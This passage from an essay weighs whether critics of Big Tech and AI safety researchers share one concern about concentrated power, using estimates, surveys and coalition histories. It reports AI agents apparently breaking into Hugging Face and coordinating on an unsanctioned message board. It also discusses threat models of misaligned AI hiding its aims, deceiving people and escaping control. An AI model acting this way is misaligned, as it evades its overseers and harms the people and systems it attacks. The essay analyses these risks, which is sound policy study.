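Automation would reduce the bargaining power of the invented country's people. Suppose its government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers. If half the workforce went on strike, the government would lose 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasted. After automation, it still collects $100 billion, but only $5 billion comes from workers and the rest from AI companies. The same strike would then cost it 2.5% of its revenue.

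Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it still is. Countries with strong courts and honest elections might therefore cope with AI revenue too. But Norway still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if the state could do without its people. On the other hand, a government might find AI much harder to tax than oil, because AI companies can move some of their business abroad. In that case, the government would still need its citizens' money.

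The concern also appears in academic economics. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers a future in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do great damage, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### The estimates of November 2026

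In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Forethought newsletter contributor nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company.

Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The figure is low mainly because a government can notice when one of its companies is growing dangerously strong, and is usually strong enough to step in. This argument is reasonable for a company that visibly builds factories and hires lobbyists, but weaker for hidden loyalties, which a government would not see. Someone who thinks such loyalties would be easy to hide should put the figure above 8%.

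The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so it is too high as a forecast for anyone who doubts either. Someone who gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would multiply 23% by 0.6 and 0.5 to get about 7%. Assuming that alignment is solved also excludes futures in which AI escapes human control and nobody is in charge.

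According to nonplus, these ranges are wide and mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep a person's guesses consistent with each other, but it can't make them accurate. If a route to power has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole route has about an 8% chance. With a 70% chance at each step, the total rises to about 17%, and few people can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance when judging something that has never happened.

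Nobody has controlled humanity's future before, so there is no historical frequency to check the estimate against. It would be a mistake to rely on the difference between 23% and, say, 10%. The estimates are more useful for showing where their author and a reader disagree. A reader who expects AI companies to outwit their governments, for instance, can change that one judgement and see how the estimates change. The ranking of heads of government above company bosses is somewhat more reliable than the total, because governments already have armies.

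### Would institutions, rivals or slow automation prevent it?

One reason for optimism is that almost everyone, including most people who are now powerful, would lose if a tiny group took control. So voters, journalists, courts and rival politicians would have reasons to resist. Local votes against data centres in November 2026 show that ordinary people can still frustrate very rich companies.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a future in which citizens use AI to check whether politicians' claims fit the evidence or contradict their earlier statements. These checks now take time and expertise, and cheap AI would make them easier. But Page also describes a darker future of state surveillance like the one in George Orwell's *1984*.

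Safety researchers reply that people can only resist what they understand in time. 80,000 Hours worries that AI development will be too secret and too fast to follow, and that people will rely on AI advisers slightly biased towards the companies that made them. It admits that nobody knew how persuasive AI would become. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

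Covert bias seems to persuade people much less than open argument does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue against people's opinions on an economic policy for eight weeks. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. So the scenario in which Apex's assistants covertly talk a whole country into a merger looks less likely than an open campaign, which opponents could at least see and answer.

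Rivals might catch up with any leader. Forethought expects AI that can do AI research to speed up its own improvement, which could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. But this effect might be weak. Progress might also come more from giving models longer to work on each question than from expensive training, which would let more companies compete. Forethought answers that frontier AI has some features of a natural monopoly, with huge upfront costs and low costs for each extra customer, and that a leader could buy up chips or lobby for rules that hold others back.

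Competition would help most against hidden loyalties and exclusive access, because rivals with equally good AI could inspect each other's systems and defend against attacks. It would do much less about a president who openly demands obedient robots. He only needs robots good enough to replace his own soldiers, even if their AI isn't the best in the world, and five competing companies might all be willing to sell them.

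Automation could also take a very long time, because armies are cautious and robots are still expensive. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, which might fall below $1 with mass production. Experts disagree widely about the pace. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of AI automating all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap between the answers suggests neither date deserves much confidence.

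Forethought replies that war or the fear of war could push armies to automate quickly, and that a coup might need only a small part of an army. Slow automation would still make a sudden coup less likely, since courts and legislatures would have decades to write rules for robot soldiers. Slow automation is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the change to be gradual anyway. A better objection to their argument is that gradual change gives voters many elections to respond, provided that elections still affect what the government does.

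Fear that AI won't reliably follow orders might deter some would-be dictators, because an AI used to seize power may keep it for itself. Forethought agrees that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. But a system that hides its aims could fool a leader, and the coup might succeed for a while before the AI turned on him.

80,000 Hours does not claim to know whether concentrated power would make the other risks from AI better or worse overall. Some people who worry about AI see advantages in it. They argue that a single developer would have no competitors to race, so it could take more time over safety. If only one actor had dangerous AI, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons, and if one country ruled the world, there would be no war between great powers. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could reduce these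 dangers too, and that the contest to become sole ruler might make everyone more reckless.

80,000 Hours also worries that campaigning against power grabs could cause them. Detailed accounts of how to take over a country might give someone ideas, and leaders who believe their rivals are planning a coup may try to move first. Stricter government control of AI companies could make a coup by officials easier. For these reasons, it advises most people to keep the danger in mind for now and leave direct work on the problem to those well placed to do it.

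## Whether the two groups are describing one problem

The case against Big Tech and the warnings of AI safety researchers involve the same few AI companies, but they may not describe the same problem.

Researchers tried to join the two sets of concerns before the quarrel of 2023. In 2018, Seth Baum proposed that people worried about near-term AI and those worried about long-term AI unite around making AI benefit society. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote two later papers. In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone warned that the distinction between near and long term "risks causing confusion and fuelling conflict". In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that scholars could "converge and cooperate" on particular policies while keeping their own perspectives.

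These papers mostly asked researchers to cooperate. A more political argument appeared in 2023:

1. A few AI companies decide what gets built, and almost nobody outside them can hold them to account.
2. This unaccountable power is the root cause of both the harm that AI does now and the catastrophes it might cause later.
3. People who want to prevent a harm should restrain whoever causes it.

Therefore, both groups should work to restrain the same companies.

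The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how capable chatbots are. If they are unreliable text generators, the companies are pushing them into jobs they do badly, and if they are close to superintelligence, the companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, a few executives decide without asking anyone else. The two groups could campaign together to slow the companies down while still disagreeing about the rest.

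### Is concentrated power the root cause?

The premise that a few companies decide what gets built leaves out governments. Michigan chose to automate its fraud accusations, and Forethought's newsletter attributed most of the risk of extreme concentration of power to heads of government. Adding governments to the list of actors to restrain somewhat complicates the argument, because governments are also the most obvious means of restraining companies.

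The claim about a root cause is too strong. People can share an opponent for unrelated reasons. Some neighbours might want to close a chemical plant because its fumes make them ill, and others because they think a tank will explode. They might march together, but a filter on the chimney would not stop the tank from exploding.

If concentrated power were the root cause of unsafe AI, removing it should remove most of the danger. But suppose a court splits Larkfield, the invented AI company, into ten competing firms. Any firm that spends an extra six months on safety tests may now lose customers to the other nine. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions.

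More developers also mean more chances for an accident. If each of the ten firms independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Even if the original Larkfield had a 5% chance, five times that of each successor, the world would still be safer with one company.

Without rivals to race, Larkfield might even take more care. That wouldn't answer the critics, because hospitals would still have to pay whatever it charged and nobody could make it stay careful.

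A catastrophe could also come from a developer with little money or influence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe an AI system for designing medicines that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of which might be deadlier than known ones. The paper adds that language models could help small groups, or even individuals, make biological weapons. Defenders of the 2023 argument could reply that such groups would probably use a large company's model. Even then, the danger would come from who can get the model, and breaking up the company wouldn't remove it.

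Despite these objections, a lack of outside checks does make both kinds of harm more likely, so the two groups' concerns share a cause, though it is one among several. It let Michigan go on accusing people, and it would let a developer skip a safety test. This claim is weaker than the 2023 argument, which equates "few" with "unaccountable". A regulated electricity company can be a monopoly and still answer to inspectors, while ten small AI developers might answer to nobody.

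Even a shared cause would not settle what to do. An opinion piece in *Time* recommends independent audits of AI laboratories. Audits have uncovered bias in facial recognition and might also catch AI systems that subvert human control, so both groups could support a law requiring audits. But auditors have limited time, and someone would have to decide whether they look for wrongful decisions about benefits or for hidden goals in AI systems. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such trade-offs may exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

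### Would the owners keep their power?

Some safety researchers have a more basic objection to the idea that the two groups are describing one problem. They think a company that built superintelligence would soon lose control of it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, argues this in *Control Inversion* (2025).

Aguirre says that people have meaningful control over an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could do almost none of this with a superintelligence. They would be competing for control with a system that is faster and better at strategy. Competition between companies would also push them to hand more decisions to AI and spend less time on safeguards.

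He compares the people in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she spends a week on a decision, her staff do almost a year's work. By the time she answers, the question is out of date. She could rely on summaries, but then whoever writes them has much of the power.

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, traces this problem to systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and so could replace people entirely. Current systems may be highly capable but narrow, general but dependent on human oversight, or autonomous within a limited area. Aguirre expects systems that combine all three to "absorb power" from their owners rather than empower them as a tool would. Being first to build superintelligence would therefore determine only who released it. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies racing to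 build it, wrote in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the paper touches on "some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

If Aguirre is right, Larkfield's founders would not become dictators, because they would lose their power along with everyone else. An elected government that built the same system would lose control of it too. Public accountability would help only if it stopped the government from building the system or made it wait for a safe method. Aguirre thinks controlled superintelligence might be possible with formally verified systems, which have mathematically proven properties. But he says this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

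The comparison with the slow chief executive is weaker than it looks, because real chief executives can't follow most of what happens in a large company either, and they manage with deputies, auditors and rules. Larkfield's founders could similarly use AI systems they trust to monitor the others. That would work only if the trusted systems were trustworthy, so the founders would first have to solve alignment.

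Aguirre also argues that control would be impossible or meaningless even with perfect alignment, because people couldn't keep up with what the AI was doing. Being unable to keep up matters much more to an inspector than to a would-be ruler. If the AI reliably did what Larkfield's founders would have wanted, they would get their way without understanding how, and nobody else would be any freer.

Others doubt that a superintelligence could do without people. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) argues that it would need humans to provide energy and computer chips, so it would have a reason to preserve humanity until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could make money on the financial markets and persuade or deceive people into helping. I find it convincing that it could get help this way, since people do many kinds of work for employers they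 know little about. But the Noema article is right that an AI can't get rid of human workers while it needs them.

### Fear of a ruler and fear of the machine

The fear of a human ruler and the fear of an AI takeover rest on opposite assumptions about alignment. Larkfield's founders can rule through their machines only if the machines obey them, whereas an AI takeover requires machines that disobey.

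| | A few people own the most capable AI | Many people own comparable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | The owners could rule through obedient machines | The owners can check one another, though some may misuse their AI |
| Alignment fails | AI could take power from its few owners | AI could take power as soon as one owner loses control |

One person can still hold both fears. Suppose someone expects superintelligence and gives alignment a 50% chance of success. If alignment succeeds, they accept the newsletter's estimate of a 23% chance that a tiny group of people takes control. If it fails, they think there is a 30% chance that AI takes over. Overall, they should then put the chance of control by a tiny group at 11.5% and the chance of an AI takeover at 15%, or 26.5% for one or the other.

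Suppose that a breakthrough raises the chance of alignment to 80%. The chance of an AI takeover falls to 6%, but the chance of human rulers rises to 18.4%. The total is 24.4%, barely lower than before. The 30% is invented, and a higher figure would make alignment look more valuable. But in any such calculation, solving alignment replaces some of the risk of an AI takeover with a risk of rule by the AI's owners.

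Daniel Kokotajlo takes both dangers seriously. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said "we haven't solved the alignment problem". *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with several others, has two endings. In one, misaligned AI wipes out humanity. In the other, researchers solve alignment and a small committee of officials and executives ends up in control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise warns that aligned superintelligence would not solve some problems for us, such as reaching agreements to share power.

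Most of the critics' case does not depend on any assumption about superintelligence, as Michigan's fraud software showed. The two groups come closest to describing one problem when they discuss AI that does what a few owners want, and are furthest apart when they discuss AI that no one controls.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Another reason many critics give for rejecting a common cause is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming and flatters the companies. Roytburg and Miller call this the Distraction Argument and list it as one of two tensions that limit collaboration between the fields.

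In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender, one of the four authors who answered the pause letter, complained that AI executives had met President Biden and made "toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. The editors of *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to them. According to the Noema article, one danger might crowd out another because people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it.

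A company that warns that its product could end the world is also flattering itself. It is telling investors that the product is enormously powerful and telling governments that they will need the company's help. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay that accuses Sam Altman of casting OpenAI as "humanity's champion", which must build a godlike intelligence to restrain it.

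AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that studies automated decisions, shares this frustration but accepts that powerful AI carries long-term risks. It wants the debate to focus on accountability instead of human-level AI (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*).

Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction argument by asking whether warnings of extinction have had the effects critics describe. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their evidence is easy to check. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT's success explains this better than any warning does. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias,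 fraud and job losses.

These examples show that politicians could hear warnings about extinction and still act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done without the warnings. The clearest example on the other side is Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers.

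On flattery, Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products, since exaggerating them would invite regulation. This is a fair point about rules that would be costly to the company, but a large company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. A warning that flatters a company may also be true.

### What the survey experiments found

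The best direct test of distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

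If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how their ratings differed from the control group's. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
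| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people see AI as more capable of causing existential harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

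This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five items once and answered straight away.

The experiments can't show what happens to funding or lawmaking. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a foundation that gives $1 million to one group can't give the same million to another, and a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

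The known funding figures show little sign of a collapse. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, after the spring's warnings about extinction. The foundation's annual support for DAIR thus rose from about $333,000 to $550,000, and its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League also grew. But two grantees of one foundation are a small sample, and nobody knows what they would have received if the public had spent that spring discussing bias.

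### Do the two fields study the same problems?

Two groups might also work on one problem without noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems in 3,555 research papers gathered by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers come from the FAccT and AIES conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

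The two researchers drew up a detailed list of risks for each field, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned the paper up to three risks, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. If an ethics paper matched a risk on the safety list, or a safety paper matched one on the ethics list, that suggested the fields shared a problem.

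Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven shared risks. Researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and poorly specified requirements. They also study secrecy about training data, malicious use, weak governance and how systems behave on data unlike their training data. The two groups often approach these risks differently. For example, ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to decide who is accountable, while safety researchers want it to make systems technically reliable.

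Concentration of power is not among the seven, but the fields study it under different names. The ethics list includes corporate capture of governance and regulation, which the annotator recorded 75 times, and the safety list includes political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups, with 20 instances. These categories closely match the critics' fear of captured regulators and the safety researchers' fear of a power grab.

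Power is more visible in the 163 papers that engage closely with the other field or try to combine the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read these papers in full and label the risks and remedies they discuss. It applied the label "Concentration of AI power" to about 25 of them: 14% of the papers that place the two fields' concerns side by side, 15% of those that try to bridge the fields and 19% of those that attack the other field. Concern with power therefore doesn't make researchers friendlier to the other field, though the 19% is only about six papers.

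These numbers are weak evidence about campaigners, because the collection leaves out most policy reports and online forums, where much of the argument about power takes place. No one independently checked the lists of risks the annotator assigned or the labels the model applied. So the study shows that power is a minor subject in the two research literatures, but it can't show how far the wider groups agree about it.

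Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control belong on "a common continuum of power asymmetry and loss of human agency". That description fits both a wrongly accused benefits claimant and a citizen under an automated dictatorship, because other people have gained power over each of them. It fits an AI takeover less well, because the people who owned the AI would lose their power too.

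## Joint statements and coalitions, and who stayed out

In 2025 and 2026, some critics of Big Tech and some AI safety researchers signed several of the same statements, which they could do without agreeing on what the problem was. The most ambitious was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. Three years earlier, the same institute had published the pause letter that set off the quarrel.

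### A meeting without the AI companies

The institute had drawn up principles before, with a very different group of people. In 2017 more than 100 prominent people in technology attended a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them. By 2026 all three ran companies competing to build the most capable AI.

This time the institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice" (Nguyen 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*). She had noticed that companies' size and money let their views dominate other events.

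Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. About 90 people then met at a hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and allies of Donald Trump.

The Future of Life Institute's web page for the meeting has biographies of people from both sides of the AI debate. Some worked on catastrophic risk, at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US. Others came from groups that deal with present harms, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The biography of Colin McGlynn, an adviser at the campaign group Demand Progress, describes the tensions between AI ethics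 and AI safety as "counterproductive for both sides".

According to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, the authors wrote most of the text over several workshops, and the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend the meeting. The institute wrote the preamble.

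Nguyen reports that at least 94% of those present approved each principle. That is remarkable for such a mixed group, but the institute had chosen the guests, and a principle that divided them would probably not have made it into the text. Signing the January version also means agreeing only with "the spirit" of the principles, not with every line.

The finished text has 33 principles under five headings. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, gives the number as 34. A draft on the meeting's web page lists one principle, on honesty about what AI systems can do, under two headings. Counting it twice would give 34, which may explain the difference.

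### The six principles on power

Six of the principles come under the heading "Avoiding Concentration of Power". The table shows the share of voters who agreed with each one in a poll for the institute. Percentages are rounded.

| Principle | What signatories want | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI Monopolies | No monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation and endanger new businesses | 69% | 24% | 7% |
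| Shared Prosperity | A broad sharing of the wealth that AI creates | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| No Corporate Welfare | No exemptions from oversight and no government bailouts for AI companies | 70% | 19% | 10% |
| Genuine Value Creation | Priority for solving real problems | 71% | 21% | 9% |
| Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | Democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life | 66% | 24% | 10% |
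| Avoid Societal Lock-In | No severe limits on humanity's future options and no permanent loss of control over its future | 72% | 21% | 7% |

The principles on monopolies and bailouts could have come from the AI Now Institute, which called an energy bill a "backdoor bailout" eight months later. The principle on lock-in is closer to safety researchers' fear of a permanent regime. The principle on democratic authority covers both concerns. It rejects decisions by "unilateral corporate or government decree", so it would apply both to Michigan's automated fraud accusations and to a council of officials and executives that ran all AI development. Few AI companies would admit to breaking the principle on genuine value, which has little to do with power.

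Regulatory capture comes under a different heading, on accountability, where signatories say that AI companies must not have "undue influence" over their own rules.

None of this settles what to do about a monopoly. If Larkfield, the invented AI company, had 70% of the market, every signatory could object but they might disagree about whether to break it up, regulate its prices or make it share its compute. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the parts on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they can become policy. The text also takes no position on open weights or on companies slowing down together, which the Open Weights and Pacing the Frontier letters address.

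A more serious gap concerns coups. Signatories want people to be able to override AI systems and switch them off, but the section on human control doesn't specify which people. Suppose a president who lost an election orders his robot soldiers to fire on a crowd and they refuse. Because he is human and commands the army, the section could be read as supporting his power to override them. Other principles, on liberty and democratic authority, would count against him, but the Declaration has no rule for deciding between them and human control. Forethought, by contrast, wants AI that refuses illegal orders.

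### What the poll asked

The Future of Life Institute ran the poll with the firm Tavern Research. It surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Besides rating single principles, voters had to choose between pairs of opposing statements. The pair on power appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026):

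- Statement A was that AI "must not create monopolies or concentrate control in a few hands". It added that many people should share the benefits and that the public should guide the big decisions.
- Statement B was that top AI will concentrate because it takes huge amounts of compute, capital and talent, and that this can bring faster progress. It added that policy should not punish size with "heavy antitrust or forced sharing".

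Sixty-nine per cent chose A, 16% chose B and 15% were unsure. This was the weakest result among the six pairs. On human control, 77% chose A, and 80% chose A in a pair summing up the whole Declaration.

The choice is lopsided because statement A lists good things without mentioning any drawbacks, whereas B combines a prediction with objections to two policies. A voter could easily expect AI to concentrate, dislike the prospect and still think that breaking up companies would make it worse, and neither statement fits that view. The wording of the single principle on monopolies is also slanted, since it describes them as stifling innovation before respondents judge whether to avoid them. A question that included a drawback, such as slower medical research or more expensive AI services, would have been a better measure of how much people care.

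The support crosses party lines. When asked to choose between two summary statements, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the pro-human one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

Other campaigners have found similar results. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) found that people agreed by a margin of 52 points that a small group of private technology companies should not make the decisions about AI. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 70% of 2,257 likely voters did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority. All three organisations had a reason to want these results, but the local votes against data centres in November 2026, which had practical consequences, are consistent with them.

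### Who signed and who did not

The Declaration's website later listed more than 900 people and 313 organisations as signatories. The critics of Big Tech who signed included Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the Tech Oversight Project and Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate power. The safety researchers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Manheim, who had signed the FAccT statement of 2023 with Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, also signed the Declaration. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed as well.

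Whittaker is the most surprising signatory, since she had mocked the 2023 statement on extinction. The Declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. She could have signed without changing her mind, because someone who thinks superintelligence is mostly marketing gives up nothing by banning it.

As of spring 2026, the list of organisations did not include the AI Now Institute, Gebru's DAIR or Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, all among the best-known critics. None of the three appears to have publicly explained its absence.

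Their absence doesn't prove that they refused, since an organisation may be missing because its board has to approve every signature or because nobody asked in time. The ACLU, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, are not on the list either, although the meeting's web page includes staff from all three. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, is also missing as an organisation, though several of its employees signed as individuals.

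AI Now's published views suggest a possible objection. Brennan and colleagues write that AI often doesn't work well on its own terms. If so, a text about off-switches and superintelligence gives too much weight to the companies' account of their product.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a similar doubt about a real incident in July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the institute's summary of her comments to NBC News, she was sceptical of how serious the hack was because the companies had released so little detail. She blamed "a task with poor parameters" and rejected the idea that AI had acted without human control.

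The next month, METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A badly written task may have started this, but it doesn't explain why nobody stopped it.

Organizations could sign despite doubts about the technology. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union movement, signed and added its own statement, in which it warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable, stressed the technology's limits and asked for stronger collective bargaining. AI Now could have done something similar, so either it had other reasons for not signing or it thought an added statement would not be enough.

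### Four other campaigns

The AI Now Institute had already helped build a coalition without the safety researchers. In July 2025, more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to counter the White House's AI plan. In its announcement, AI Now says the rules should not come from "Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists". It wants teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities AI affects most to decide how institutions use it and to be free to reject some systems altogether.

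The plan sets out a shared mission, and its members make the detailed proposals. For example, the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* recommends blocking mergers and separating the parts of the largest companies' AI businesses. DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League joined the plan, but no prominent AI safety organisation is listed as a member. Ten of the roughly 90 members later signed the Declaration, including Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers and TechEquity.

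Three weeks before the plan's launch, critics and safety groups had together defeated a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Public Citizen and AI Now opposed it, and so did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which work on the dangers of advanced AI. The groups didn't have to agree on what the danger was, because one that wanted rules on hiring software and one that wanted rules on biological weapons both needed states to be free to pass laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

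Another campaign concerned OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to prevent this in an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that AI could cause human extinction. Public Citizen, which had argued since 2024 that OpenAI no longer behaved like a charity, separately pressed California's attorney general. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October it completed a different restructuring and became a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider a public mission as well as profit.

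The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) came from the safety side. Its only demand is the prohibition that the Declaration later repeated. The accompanying explanation mentions power, listing "disempowerment" and losses of freedom and control among the concerns. The statement had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described its backers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. Some signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The well-known names the institute publicised came from science, business, politics and entertainment, but did not include leading critics of Big Tech.

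| Campaign | Demand about power | Critics of Big Tech | AI safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a ban on state AI laws (2025) | States keep the right to regulate AI companies | AI Now, Public Citizen | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | The Senate removed the ban, 99 to 1 |
| Letters on OpenAI (2025) | A nonprofit keeps control of the company | Public Citizen | Russell, Hinton | OpenAI kept formal nonprofit control in a new structure |
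| People's AI Action Plan (July 2025) | The public, not industry lobbyists, shapes AI policy | AI Now, DAIR, Algorithmic Justice League, Public Citizen | No prominent organisation | The White House published its own plan |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | None among the publicised names | Bengio, Russell, Hinton | No prohibition |
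| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | The six principles above | Whittaker, Public Citizen | Bengio, Russell | No law yet; an advertising campaign of up to $8 million accompanied it |

Unlike the broad statements, the campaigns that got results asked a particular official or legislature to reject a proposal by a certain date. Blocking a proposal is easier than agreeing on a replacement, so these victories don't show that the two groups could write an AI law together.

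After the Senate vote, Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order, Spitfire News reports. By June 2026, AI Now and Demand Progress were fighting another federal bill that would have overridden many of those laws.

### Why the groups still distrust each other

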